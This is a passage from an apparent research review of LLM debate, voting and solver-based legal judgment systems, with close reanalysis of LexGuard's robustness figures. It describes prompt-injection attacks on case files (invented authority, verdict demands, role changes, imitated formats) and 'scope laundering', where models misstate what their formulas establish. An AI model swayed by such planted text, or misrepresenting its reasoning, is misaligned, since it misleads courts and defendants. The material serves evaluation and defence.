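3. The claim starts at a neutral 0.5 and moves to $0.5 + 0.5\,h(E) - 0.5\,h(-E)$, where $h(x) = x^2/(1+x^2)$ for positive $x$ and 0 otherwise.
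4. The answer is yes if the result is at least 0.5. If it lies between 0.49 and 0.51, a judge model decides the case afresh.

This example uses the claim that Roth committed fraud in the original watch case and ignores any links between the arguments. The supporting argument, that he lied and Keller handed him the watch, scores 0.6. The attacking argument, that Keller kept her eyes on him and never gave up control, scores 0.7. On these scores alone, $E = -0.1$ and the claim ends at about 0.495, so the judge model would have to decide. But the scores are close enough for a clash. If the attack wins the clash, the support drops to 0.45, the attack rises to 0.85, the claim falls to about 0.43 and the answer is no.

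Adding up scores works better for questions of degree than for statutes. Suppose the supporters list three facts, that Roth lied, ran and kept the watch, and each scores 0.6. The single attack, about control, scores 0.9. Then $E = 0.9$, the claim rises to about 0.72 and the answer is fraud. A logic solver with the same facts would reject fraud because one element is missing. Someone who wanted a conviction could exploit this by filling the narrative with incriminating but inessential details.

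Cao and colleagues tested the system on two tasks, recognising hearsay and recognising problems that concern the courts. It was about as accurate as an ordinary debate among three agents. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it scored 76.7% on hearsay against 77.6% for debate, and both scored 75.5% on the other task. With the smaller Flash-Lite model, adding clashes raised accuracy on hearsay from 64.9% to 72.8%, and adding the judge model as well raised it to 74.5%.

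The graph's main advantage is that people can correct it. A lawyer can reject an argument based on the claim that "every lawyer calls this a textbook fraud", and the program then recalculates the answer.

### Debate and repeated sampling at equal cost

Debates use many model calls, so a fair test allows a simpler method the same number. Usually, that method is to ask one model the same question several times independently and take the majority answer. Steging and colleagues come close to such a test on their privacy questions. A vote of ten independent agents scored 89.0, while three agents who revised their answers twice, using nine calls in total, scored 90.3. On 250 questions, that gap is about three answers.

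*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared voting with debate on seven tests, mostly of general knowledge and reasoning. Voting on the first answers of five Qwen2.5-7B agents gave an average accuracy of 76.9%. Two rounds of debate gave 73.8% and five rounds 70.5%, although debate used more model calls. The gap between voting and two rounds of debate comes from the simple arithmetic test, without which voting averages 73.2% and two rounds of debate 73.4%. For Llama 3.1 8B, voting stays about 2.5 points ahead even without arithmetic.

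They also offer a mathematical explanation. Suppose an agent's belief in the right answer is $p = a/(a+b)$, where $a$ and $b$ act like counts of earlier votes for and against it. The agent reads $n$ answers from similar agents, each right with probability $p$, and adds them to its counts. Its expected new belief is

$$\frac{a+np}{a+b+n} = p$$

so on average, reading the other answers changes nothing. Voting does help, because it combines separate chances of being right. If five independent agents are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 68% of the time.

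The proof assumes that agents count answers without weighing the reasons for them. But an agent that quotes an overlooked exception gives the others a reason as well as a vote, so legal debate could in principle do better than the formula predicts.

Debate has rarely outperformed independent sampling on the general tests that researchers have used. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) compares three agents debating over three rounds with nine independent samples. Debate had no advantage on any task, and sampling scored 2.3 points higher on common-sense questions. Nearly all the benefit of debate came from the first exchange. Agents corrected each other more often when teams mixed different models. Mixed teams overturned 64% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 43% for teams of identical models.

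In *Think More or Read More?* (2026), repeated sampling matched or beat debate in 93% of 980 settings with equal token budgets, and debate was significantly better in only 0.5%. The gap was widest when budgets were tight, because reading other agents' answers left each agent fewer tokens for its own reasoning.

Debate can also lower accuracy. On a set of hard mathematics problems in *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), Ministral-3-8B scored 24.7% with a single answer and 20.7% after debate. It scored 48.3% when each agent revised its own work alone, which took less than half the compute of debate. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports a more typical result, in which debate slightly beat voting on average, with many wins and losses cancelling out, much as they did for Steging and colleagues. In the logic puzzles of *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025),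 longer debates had no clear effect on accuracy, and the agents' accuracy before the debate best predicted their accuracy after it.

In all these comparisons, the agents are free to agree. The missing test for agents with assigned sides would compare the courtroom version with a vote of about four independent answers.

### How agents come to share errors

Voting corrects errors only if the agents make different ones, and communication makes their errors more alike. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, had three copies of a small model debate for three rounds. In a control condition, each agent reconsidered its own answer for three rounds without seeing the others'. Debate was 0.5 to 1.2 points more accurate than a vote on the first answers, depending on the model. But debate also produced unanimous wrong answers 3.1 to 7.4 points more often than the control condition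 did.

The researchers also estimated how many independent voters the three agents were worth. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the agents' being right or wrong, the number is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{3}{1+2\rho}$$

which is 3 when their errors are independent and 1 when they always succeed or fail together. On questions where the agents had first disagreed, twelve rounds of debate left the equivalent of 1.02 to 1.07 voters, a correlation of at least 0.9. Agents who worked alone were still worth 1.70 to 2.10. A legal decision that cites the agreement of three debating agents therefore has little more behind it than one agent's opinion.

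The agents' explanations can be misleading too, because agents often choose an answer before writing the reasoning that is supposed to support it. Batra and colleagues made agents choose an answer right after reading the other agents' answers, before writing any reasoning. Of the answers that Qwen3.5-9B went on to change in debate, 65% had already changed at that point, compared with 22% in the control condition.

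In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) studied debates in which at least one agent started with the right answer and another disagreed. They counted a debate as collapsed if it did not end in agreement on the right answer. When two copies of Qwen3-32B debated common-sense questions without a judge, 82% of these debates collapsed. With a judge model, the figure fell to 41%.

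Half of that improvement is less impressive than it seems, because a debate without a judge counts as a collapse if the agents still disagree at the end, whereas a judge has to pick an answer. When two agents disagree and one is right, a judge who tossed a coin would fail 50% of the time, so a 41% failure rate is only modestly better than chance. With three agents, adding a judge raised the collapse rate in this test from 43% to 50%, although overall accuracy was slightly higher.

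Yao and colleagues also told agents to be anything from agreeable "peacemakers" to independent "troublemakers". Teams made up only of peacemakers tended to do worst, and the best teams often mixed the two, but the differences were mostly small. Assigning sides prevents agents from drifting into agreement more strictly than these instructions do, because each advocate must keep arguing. The judge model alone must then decide who is right, and the advocates' skill and the order of their arguments can influence its decision.

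### Whether debate makes a judge steadier

Accuracy aside, debate might make a judge more consistent. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures consistency with SAGE, a set of 650 general questions with six candidate answers each. A judge compares every pair of answers in both orders, and a pair counts as unstable if the two verdicts conflict. A second measure counts how many verdicts would have to change to form a consistent ranking.

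Panels of different models that judged separately and combined their verdicts were slightly steadier than their best member. On easy comparisons, a panel of weaker models reduced the share of unstable pairs from 13.3% to 11.6%. Debate among copies of one model usually had the opposite effect:

| Judge | Easy pairs, alone | Easy pairs, debate | Hard pairs, alone | Hard pairs, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
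| Qwen3-4B | 12.9% | 33.4% | 38.6% | 65.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 18.0% | 26.1% | 64.9% | 51.8% |

The one improvement from debate, for Qwen3-30B-A3B on hard pairs, is doubtful. In the paper's main results, the same model working alone has 41.3% unstable pairs on the hard set, lower than the debate's 51.8%. Changing the number of rounds, the agents' personas or the way they took turns did not make debate steadier than a judge working alone.

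A method that takes less computation worked better. When a judge model wrote down its criteria once for each question and then applied them to every pair of answers, instability fell by 16.1%. The legal equivalent would be to list the elements of theft and fraud before reading any arguments. However, Feng and colleagues used no legal cases, and reversing the order of two answers is a milder test than rewording a set of facts.

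### When the narrative is slanted

Steging, Nguyen, Cao and their colleagues added no manipulative framing to their test questions, so high accuracy on them doesn't show that agents resist manipulation. Agents that catch an overlooked exception may all still accept a planted expert opinion. Voting can amplify the error, by the same arithmetic that makes it useful on questions without such framing. If a slanted line leads each of five agents to independently choose fraud 60% of the time, their majority will choose it about 68% of the time.

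*OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Jeong and Lee, 2026) comes closer to testing slant. Criminal judgments usually describe the facts from the prosecution's point of view, and models trained on them tend to convict. In the paper's system, a judge model decides whether the facts fit the offence, whether the act was justified and whether the person was responsible. At each stage, a defence lawyer agent challenges the judge's first answer, and the judge reconsiders.

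They compared this with the same stages without a lawyer and with a round-table debate among agents who had no assigned sides. The cases came from Korean courts and included real acquittals. In each cell, the first figure is the share of innocent defendants whom the system convicted, and the second is the share of guilty ones whom it acquitted:

| Model | No lawyer | Round-table debate | Defence lawyer |
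|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 84% / 10% | 43% / 5% | 17% / 31% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% / 45% | 8% / 71% | 46% / 19% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 90% / 1% | 37% / 51% | 30% / 36% |

With Qwen, the average of the two error rates was 24% for both the lawyer and the debate. The lawyer had a lower average error than the debate with Llama (33% against 39%) and Gemma (33% against 44%), but it increased wrongful convictions with Llama. With GPT-4.1-mini, the lawyer reduced wrongful convictions only from 59.7% to 58.5%, while the debate reduced them to 54.9%.

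On a separate set of cases with invented acquittals, replacing the lawyer with a neutral critic raised wrongful convictions from 23% to 56%. Removing the second agent altogether produced 39% wrongful convictions and 2% wrongful acquittals, compared with 23% and 22% with the lawyer, so the average error was slightly lower with no second agent. Jeong and Lee describe the lawyer as a counterweight that shifts the threshold between guilt and innocence rather than as an aid to reasoning.

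A defence agent helps when the file is slanted against the defendant. If the file had been slanted in the defendant's favour, the same agent would have pushed the judge further in the wrong direction. Anyone who can't tell in advance which way a file is slanted would need a prosecutor agent as well.

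## Whether opposing arguments with a solver reduce manipulation

LexGuard's own developers ran the most direct test. They attacked both LexGuard and GPT-5.2, the model it uses, on its own, with text meant to change the verdict. LexGuard did better on every measure, but the largest improvement mostly reflects how often it was right before the attack, and the detailed counts in the appendix do not match the headline figures.

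### The attack test

The test cases came from two collections of Chinese criminal judgments, LeCaRDv2 and LEEC. The processed version of LEEC has 947 cases and lists the statutes separately for each defendant. The researchers did not change the facts or the correct statutes, but appended hostile text: invented authority, a demand for a verdict, a new role for the model or an imitated answer format.

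They also tried GPT-5.2 with two improved prompts modelled on work by Hu and colleagues. One guided the model through the rule, the facts for each legal element and the similar statutes to rule out, and included an instruction to keep the facts separate from hostile instructions. The other contained worked examples.

| System | Attack success rate | Clean-correct retention | Invariance | F1 under attack |
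|---|---|---|---|---|
| LexGuard | 49.9% | 15.7% | 26.0% | 55.9% |
| GPT-5.2, asked directly | 56.3% | 0.8% | 5.7% | 40.1% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning prompt | 54.2% | 1.0% | 4.0% | 42.1% |
| GPT-5.2, worked examples | 53.6% | 2.4% | 7.4% | 44.9% |

Half of LexGuard's correct answers became wrong under attack. That rate is 6.4 percentage points lower than the plain model's and less than four points lower than the same model's when given a few worked examples.

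The prompts helped only a little, which fits Hu and colleagues' results with older models. When they added elements of a similar crime to a case, worked examples cut one model's relative loss of accuracy from 31% to 3% but raised another's from 12% to 27%.

The four attacks use planted instructions and false authority, and none retells the story in slanted language. In the watch case, they would resemble a note at the end of the file ordering the model to convict Roth of fraud, not a narrative in which Keller was "completely taken in" and "let him have it". Such a note is probably easier to discard, because it isn't part of the facts the advocates have to extract. The paper's abstract nevertheless claims reduced vulnerability to "manipulative framing" in general.

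The attacks also leave out the outside opinions that Hu and colleagues tested on Farui, a Chinese legal model. Farui lost 12% of its accuracy when the file included a pupil's wrong opinion and 35% when it included a judge's. Whether LexGuard would resist a judge's wrong opinion is unknown.

### Accuracy or resistance

Retention rose from 0.8% to 15.7%, a nineteenfold increase, while the attack success rate barely moved. Dividing retention by the share of correct answers that survive the attack gives the clean accuracy that the published figures imply:

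$$\text{LexGuard: } \frac{0.1571}{1-0.4988} \approx 31\% \qquad \text{Plain model: } \frac{0.0082}{1-0.5625} \approx 1.9\%$$

If each system's two rates come from the same pooled set of pairs, LexGuard was right about 17 times as often as the plain model before the attack, and its correct answers were about 1.15 times as likely to survive. The plain model's retention would rise only from 0.8% to 0.9% if its correct answers survived at LexGuard's rate, but to 13.7% if it instead matched LexGuard's accuracy before the attack.

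GPT-5.2's clean accuracy is only 2%, but the standard is strict. An answer seems to count as correct only if its whole list of statutes matches the court's, and the average case has four or five. The plain model tends to add general provisions that do not apply. On LeCaRDv2, only 23% of the general provisions it named were correct, compared with 34% for LexGuard. One extra provision makes the whole list wrong, so a system that filters its output will get far more lists exactly right even if it is no harder to manipulate.

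The invariance figures are more favourable to LexGuard. Some of its unchanged answers were right both times, which again reflects accuracy, so the informative cases are those it first got wrong. If all the rates come from the same pairs, LexGuard started wrong in 69% of pairs and repeated the same wrong list in 10.3% (26.0% minus 15.7%), or about one in seven of those. The plain model started wrong in 98% and repeated the same wrong list in 4.9%, or one in twenty. So LexGuard was steadier even when its first answer was wrong, which accuracy can't explain.

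However, this steadiness may not reflect resistance to the attack. The researchers report no rerun of the same cases without hostile text, and GPT-5.2 might produce a different list on most reruns even without it. LexGuard also names fewer statutes, which makes its list easier to repeat exactly.

### Rebuilding the counts

The appendix breaks LexGuard's results down by dataset and type of attack. It gives percentages, but the samples are so small that the underlying counts can be recovered:

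| Dataset | Attack | Right before the attack | Of those, wrong after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCaRDv2 | Invented authority | 4 | 2 |
| LeCaRDv2 | Imitated format | 3 | 3 |
| LeCaRDv2 | New role | 4 | 3 |
| LeCaRDv2 | Demand for a verdict | 4 | 2 |
| LEEC | Invented authority | 3 | 2 |
| LEEC | Imitated format | 2 | 1 |
| LEEC | New role | 3 | 2 |
| LEEC | Demand for a verdict | 3 | 2 |
| Total | | 26 | 17 |

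Seventeen out of 26 is 65%, higher than the headline rates for both LexGuard and the plain model. The 95% Wilson interval runs from about 46% to 81%, so these counts are compatible with either headline rate. The interval is probably too narrow, because the number of initially correct cases hardly varies between attacks, which suggests that the researchers attacked the same handful of cases in four ways.

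The LEEC rows also list 30 to 32 pairs for each attack, but totals in that range can't produce all the printed percentages. Totals of 37 to 39 fit them exactly. The researchers may have counted cases in one column and defendants in the others.

Small samples alone can't explain why the breakdown doesn't match the headline results. The lowest attack success rate in any row is 50.0%, so no weighted average of the rows can equal the headline rate of 49.88%. LexGuard's headline retention is 15.7%, but its clean accuracy is at most 11.4% in every row, and a system can't retain more correct answers than it had. The headline F1 of 55.9% is also far above the highest row, at 35.0%. At least three of the four headline figures must therefore come from other cases or another scoring method, and the paper does not show which.

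If LexGuard's 49.88% is a single proportion, it needs at least 401 initially correct cases, because no smaller total gives that figure after rounding. The plain model's 56.25% is exactly 9 out of 16, and the rates for the two improved prompts match 13 out of 24 and 15 out of 28, so these three rates may come from much smaller samples. Averages of several rates could produce the same figures. But if the plain model had only 16 initially correct answers, the confidence interval for its rate would run from about 33% to 77%, and LexGuard's 49.9% would not be evidence of greater resistance.

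### Edits that should change the answer

The evidence is better on whether LexGuard detects changes that matter. L4M, the earlier system, had only a slight advantage at this. Chen and colleagues changed facts such as the offender's age or whether the offender had surrendered, then measured the share of affected general provisions that each model named. L4M scored 56.3%, DeepSeek V3 55.9% and GPT-4o 50.7%. A March 2026 revision, which renamed the system L4L, reported a lead of three points, 62.6% against 59.6%.

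That measure is flawed because it doesn't penalize a model for naming too many provisions and, as the researchers define it, rewards a model for naming a provision that the edit has made inapplicable. For example, if a case no longer mentions a surrender, the model should drop the rule on surrender, but the formula would count that as a miss.

For LexGuard, the researchers scored answers on their 8,000 edited pairs with partial credit. These are the main results:

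| System | Overall score | Change alignment | "Sta." |
|---|---|---|---|
| LexGuard | 0.810 | 0.835 | 0.770 |
| GPT-5.2, asked directly | 0.724 | 0.743 | 0.691 |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning prompt | 0.734 | 0.750 | 0.708 |
| GPT-5.2, worked examples | 0.736 | 0.736 | 0.736 |

The paper presents all of these as results on should-change edits, but the overall score seems to cover other edits too. In the appendix's breakdown, only about 176 of the 296 edited cases have a new correct answer. Change alignment is therefore the better measure for should-change edits, and LexGuard scores nine points higher on it than the plain model.

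Whether that lead holds depends on how failed runs are counted. The breakdown leaves out about 35 of the 296 cases because LexGuard returned no result for them. The average over the rest is 80.9%, almost exactly the headline score, so the headline score was probably calculated from these few hundred cases rather than from all 8,000 pairs. If each failure counted as zero, LexGuard's average would fall to about 71%, slightly below the plain model's 72%. The plain model may have failed sometimes too, but its single request has fewer chances to fail than LexGuard's ten. A court could rerun a failed case or pass it to a person, so counting failures as zero may be too harsh. Still, the paper should have reported how often each system failed.

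The scores also vary by type of edit. On specific offences, LexGuard scored 81% when the edit changed what the person did, but 62.5% when it changed an amount, 59% when it changed the harm and 51% when it changed a mental state or someone's role. The last three groups are small, with 13 to 24 cases each. The weak result for amounts is surprising, because solvers are best at comparing a number with a threshold. The model may have misread the amount before the solver received it.

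### Benign rewording

The paper's abstract says that LexGuard is more consistent when someone rewords a case harmlessly. The most relevant figures in the appendix are LexGuard's scores of 83.2% on 65 edits to expression and 79.8% on 29 edits that add noise. They do not establish the claim, for several reasons:

- The breakdown has no scores for the plain model.
- The scores measure accuracy after the edit, not whether the answer stayed the same.
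- The correct answer changed in about 27 of the 65 expression edits and 16 of the 29 noise edits, so these were not purely benign. Many pairs probably combine a rewording with a change of fact.
- LexGuard returned no result for 12 of the expression edits.

The column headed "Sta." may offer a better comparison. The appendix defines it as statute correctness, the share of should-change edits after which the list of statutes is exactly right, but the published numbers do not fit that definition. With worked examples, GPT-5.2 scored 0.7361 on "Sta." and 0.7359 on change alignment, an average that also gives partial credit. If both measures covered the same edits, the share of exactly right answers could not exceed that average.

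The numbers do fit another reading, in which "Sta." stands for stability and gives the score on edits that should leave the answer alone. The overall score would then be a weighted average of the other two:

$$\text{overall} = w \times \text{change alignment} + (1-w) \times \text{Sta.}$$

Solving for $w$ gives 0.61 for LexGuard and 0.62 for both the plain model and the reasoning prompt. These values are near the 59% of cases in the breakdown whose correct answer changed. With worked examples, the scores are too close together to estimate $w$. If this reading is right, LexGuard scored 0.770 on edits that should not change the answer, against 0.691 for the plain model and 0.736 with worked examples.

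This would be modest evidence in LexGuard's favour, with a lead of three to eight points. But it would still measure accuracy, and it would mix rewording with irrelevant additions and facts that happen not to affect any statute. A direct test would compare how often LexGuard gives the same list for a case and its paraphrase with how often it gives the same list when run twice on identical text.

Another measure, "bias magnitude", fell from 0.090 for the plain model to 0.024 for LexGuard. It is the difference between a system's scores on other kinds of edit and its scores on edits to form and noise, so a low figure means that performance is even across the categories. A low figure is not evidence that rewording has little effect, because a system that did equally badly on every category would score zero.

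### Telling similar statutes apart

LexGuard's clearest success is in choosing among statutes that lawyers and models confuse. The researchers gave each system a case and a group of similar statutes, and it had to pick those that applied or none. When at least one did apply, the results were:

| System | Exactly right | Missed an applicable statute | Chose a wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| LexGuard | 88.7% | 9.7% | 1.6% |
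| GPT-5.2, asked directly | 58.6% | 39.4% | 6.4% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning prompt | 55.8% | 42.2% | 6.4% |
| GPT-5.2, worked examples | 62.5% | 35.3% | 7.5% |

The systems were apparently not scored on the same cases. LexGuard's three rates fit counts of 55, 6 and 1 out of 62, or a multiple of 62, while the plain model's rates fit a total of 391. Failed runs might explain the mismatch if LexGuard was scored on 372 cases, a multiple of 62 that is 19 short of 391. Even with only 62 cases, LexGuard's confidence interval runs from about 78% to 94%, so luck is unlikely to explain its 30-point lead, but a difference in case difficulty could.

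LexGuard's success varies between groups of cases. The appendix lists 11 groups in which it made mistakes, with three or four cases in each, and it was exactly right in only 14 of these 42 cases. It got all four cases wrong in each of the groups on smuggling, safety accidents and what the paper calls drug storage. It got three of four right in the group that includes ordinary fraud and contract fraud.

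Of the 28 errors, 27 were omissions (missed statutes) and one was a wrong choice. Since these are the only groups with errors, the headline rates should also have a ratio of 27 to 1, but their ratio is 6 to 1. The two sets of figures must again come from different cases or different runs.

LexGuard's preference for omitting statutes makes some kinds of manipulation harder and others easier. Getting Roth convicted of fraud requires making the system accept a statute that doesn't apply, which it rarely did on ordinary cases, while getting him acquitted of theft only requires making it overlook one that does.

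### What the ablations isolate

An ablation removes one part of a system to see how much that part contributes. The researchers removed LexGuard's defence agent, its debate over similar statutes and its solver, one at a time, and measured how well each version found the specific offences in LeCaRDv2:

| Version | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full LexGuard | 81.0% | 77.0% | 79.0% |
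| Without the defence agent | 74.2% | 65.5% | 69.6% |
| Without statute debate | 74.3% | 61.8% | 67.5% |
| Without the solver | 66.7% | 56.1% | 61.0% |
| Plain GPT-5.2, in the ablation | 65.5% | 75.0% | 69.9% |
| Plain GPT-5.2, in the main results | 70.7% | 81.1% | 75.5% |

The paper reports two scores for the plain model, 69.9% and 75.5%, on what seems to be the same task. LexGuard's lead is nine points over the lower score but only three and a half over the higher one. Chen and colleagues use the higher score in their ablation for L4L. On LEEC, the lead on specific offences is smaller still, at 78.1% against 76.5%.

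Every reduced version of LexGuard scored below the plain model, even using the lower baseline. If the defence agent simply added something to a system that already worked, the version without it would score between the plain model and the full system. The low scores may mean that the parts depend heavily on one another, or that removing one broke the steps after it.

Recall fell by 21 points when the solver was removed, which suggests that a step was broken. The solver mainly rejects statutes, so removing it should have let more through, raising recall and lowering precision. Whatever replaced the solver must have lost many correct statutes that the advocates had proposed, but the paper does not describe the replacement.

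L4M's ablation has a more obvious fault. Chen and colleagues report that L4M without the solver scored 0.15 on general provisions and 0.65 on specific ones, with an average sentencing error of 25.3 months. All three figures are identical to those for GPT+RAG, a baseline that combines a GPT model with a search for relevant law. They appear to have reused this baseline as the version without a solver. If so, the comparison also removed the two advocates and can't show what the solver contributed.

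The sentencing results suggest a more limited role for formal checking. On LeCaRDv2, LexGuard's typical error (the root mean square) was 12.7 months, against 14.5 for the plain model. LexGuard kept its advantage when the researchers supplied the correct statutes, with errors falling to 10.0 and 13.9 months. But 94.6% of its sentences passed the legal validity test, hardly more than the plain model's 94.2%.

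None of these ablations used manipulated cases. They provide some evidence that LexGuard needs its defence agent to find the right statutes in ordinary cases, but no evidence on whether the agent makes an attack less likely to succeed.

### Separate evidence on advocates and solvers

No independent team seems to have replicated LexGuard's results, but other researchers have tested an opposing advocate without a solver and a solver without advocates.

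Jeong and Lee, whose defence lawyer agent made a judge model convict fewer innocent people and acquit more guilty ones, also varied the structure around it. Their judge normally works from a breakdown of the facts into person, victim, act and mental state, then decides in three stages. These are the results with Qwen 2.5 7B on one set of cases with invented acquittals:

| Version | Innocent people convicted | Guilty people acquitted |
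|---|---|---|
| Lawyer and full structure | 23% | 22% |
| Lawyer, no breakdown of facts | 8% | 62% |
| Lawyer, no three stages | 35% | 68% |
| Full structure, no lawyer | 39% | 2% |

Without either part of the structure, the judge acquitted most of the guilty defendants. Jeong and Lee conclude that the lawyer becomes too dominant when nothing ties the argument to specific facts and legal questions. This supports LexGuard's idea of combining an advocate with a formal framework, though their framework was a set of prompts rather than a solver.

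The combination can also fail badly. With the lawyer added, a judge already trained on invented acquittals acquitted 99.6% of the guilty. The lawyer's tone also mattered. On real acquittals, the judge convicted 59% of innocent people with a softer version of the lawyer, against 17% with the standard one. LexGuard's prompts state each agent's side in a single mild sentence, so the system may benefit less from opposing arguments than it would with more forceful instructions.

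The evidence on solvers comes from contracts. Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, in *Know Your Limits*, asked whether a clause in a confidentiality agreement supports a statement, contradicts it or does neither. A language model translated both into logic. The solver Z3, which LexGuard also uses, then gave one answer, and the language model gave another from the same formulas. The dataset has 610 examples, and always choosing the most common answer would score 48%:

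| Model | Asked directly | Model decides from the formulas | Solver decides from the formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% |

With all five models, the solver was less accurate than the model itself, and with four of them it was also less accurate than simply asking the question. This happened even though the researchers had relabelled the examples by strict logic, which should favour a solver. The solver's weakness was that it could not fill in missing assumptions. For example, unless someone writes down that spoken words are a "form" in which a company can disclose information, the solver cannot infer it and returns the answer that the clause does not settle the question.

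That caution could help resist manipulation. Claude accepted unsupported statements as supported in 20.3% of all examples when asked directly, in 8.9% when it worked from the formulas, and in 3.9% when the solver decided. For every model except GPT-OSS, the solver made this error less often than the model did when working from the formulas. In the watch case, the equivalent error would be to find that Keller gave up control of the watch when the text doesn't establish it.

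Wang and colleagues also describe "scope laundering", in which a model presents a conclusion as following from the formulas, but running them through the solver gives a different result. All five models did this. A judge model given the advocates' arguments in logical notation might therefore look rigorous while deciding by impression, and only running the solver would reveal it.

A critic could also object to LexGuard's target, because facts can be matched to statutes too rigidly. *JusticeAxis* (2026) treats such rigidity as a failure in its own right, alongside discretion with no basis in law. It contains 256 criminal cases from 18 countries. For each case, lawyers wrote two judgments, one showing each failure, to compare with the court's decision. LexGuard's tests would not detect excessive rigidity, because they score the list of statutes and the length of the sentence, not the reasoning.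 JusticeAgent, the system in *JusticeAxis*, assigns one agent to each element of the offence instead of one to each side. In the watch case, an agent responsible only for whether Keller gave up control would have to examine the decisive fact, whichever party it helped.

### The missing experiment

LexGuard differs from plain GPT-5.2 in several ways at once. It has opposing advocates, a solver, a library of statutes written as formulas, and about ten times as many model calls. An experiment that separates the first two needs four systems:

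| | Solver decides | Judge model decides |
|---|---|---|
| One neutral reader | A | B |
| Prosecutor and defence agents | C | D |

LexGuard is a version of C, and the plain model is roughly a version of B with fewer calls, so the existing comparison between them can't show whether the advocates or the solver made the difference. Testing all four setups could. Comparing A with C would show what opposing advocates add when a solver decides, and comparing B with D would show what they add when a judge model decides. If C were much better than A but D were no better than B, advocates would help only in combination with a solver.

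All four systems should work from the same statutes, and the judge model should receive the formulas too. Otherwise, the solver would benefit from better legal information as well as from formal checking. A fifth system with two neutral readers would show whether C's advantage comes from opposition or just from a second reading.

A comparison at equal cost matters because asking one model the same question repeatedly could produce many of the same gains. On average, LexGuard makes 10.3 model calls per case, takes 107 seconds and costs about 8 cents. For a similar price, GPT-5.2 could answer the question ten times and keep only the statutes it named in at least six answers. That would probably remove many surplus statutes and make the list more consistent, without advocates or formulas. The researchers did not test this.

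Each system should then receive the same versions of each case:

- the identical text a second time, to measure random variation
- a paraphrase that a lawyer has checked against the statute
- a planted instruction, as in LexGuard's own test
- a slanted narrative with no change to any relevant fact, in one version against the defendant and in another for them
- a version in which one decisive fact changes the answer.

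The slant has to run both ways because a defence agent can look effective simply by making every verdict more lenient.

For each system, the main result would be the share of correct answers lost under manipulation, minus the share lost on the plain rerun. Comparisons should use the cases that all four systems initially got right. Scoring the main offence separately from the full list of statutes would leave many more such cases.

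The sample would have to be much larger than the one in LexGuard's appendix. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall in the attack success rate from 56.3% to 49.9%, at the usual 5% significance level, a simple comparison of two systems needs about

$$\frac{7.84 \times (0.563 \times 0.437 + 0.499 \times 0.501)}{(0.563-0.499)^2} \approx 950$$

initially correct cases for each system. The appendix has 26. If systems get 31% of cases exactly right, as LexGuard's headline figures imply, that means about 3,100 pairs. At the 9% or so in the appendix, it means nearly 11,000. Running both versions of every pair at 8 cents each would cost roughly 500 dollars per system in the first case and 1,800 in the second. Lawyers' time for checking the paraphrases and slanted narratives would cost far more than the computing.
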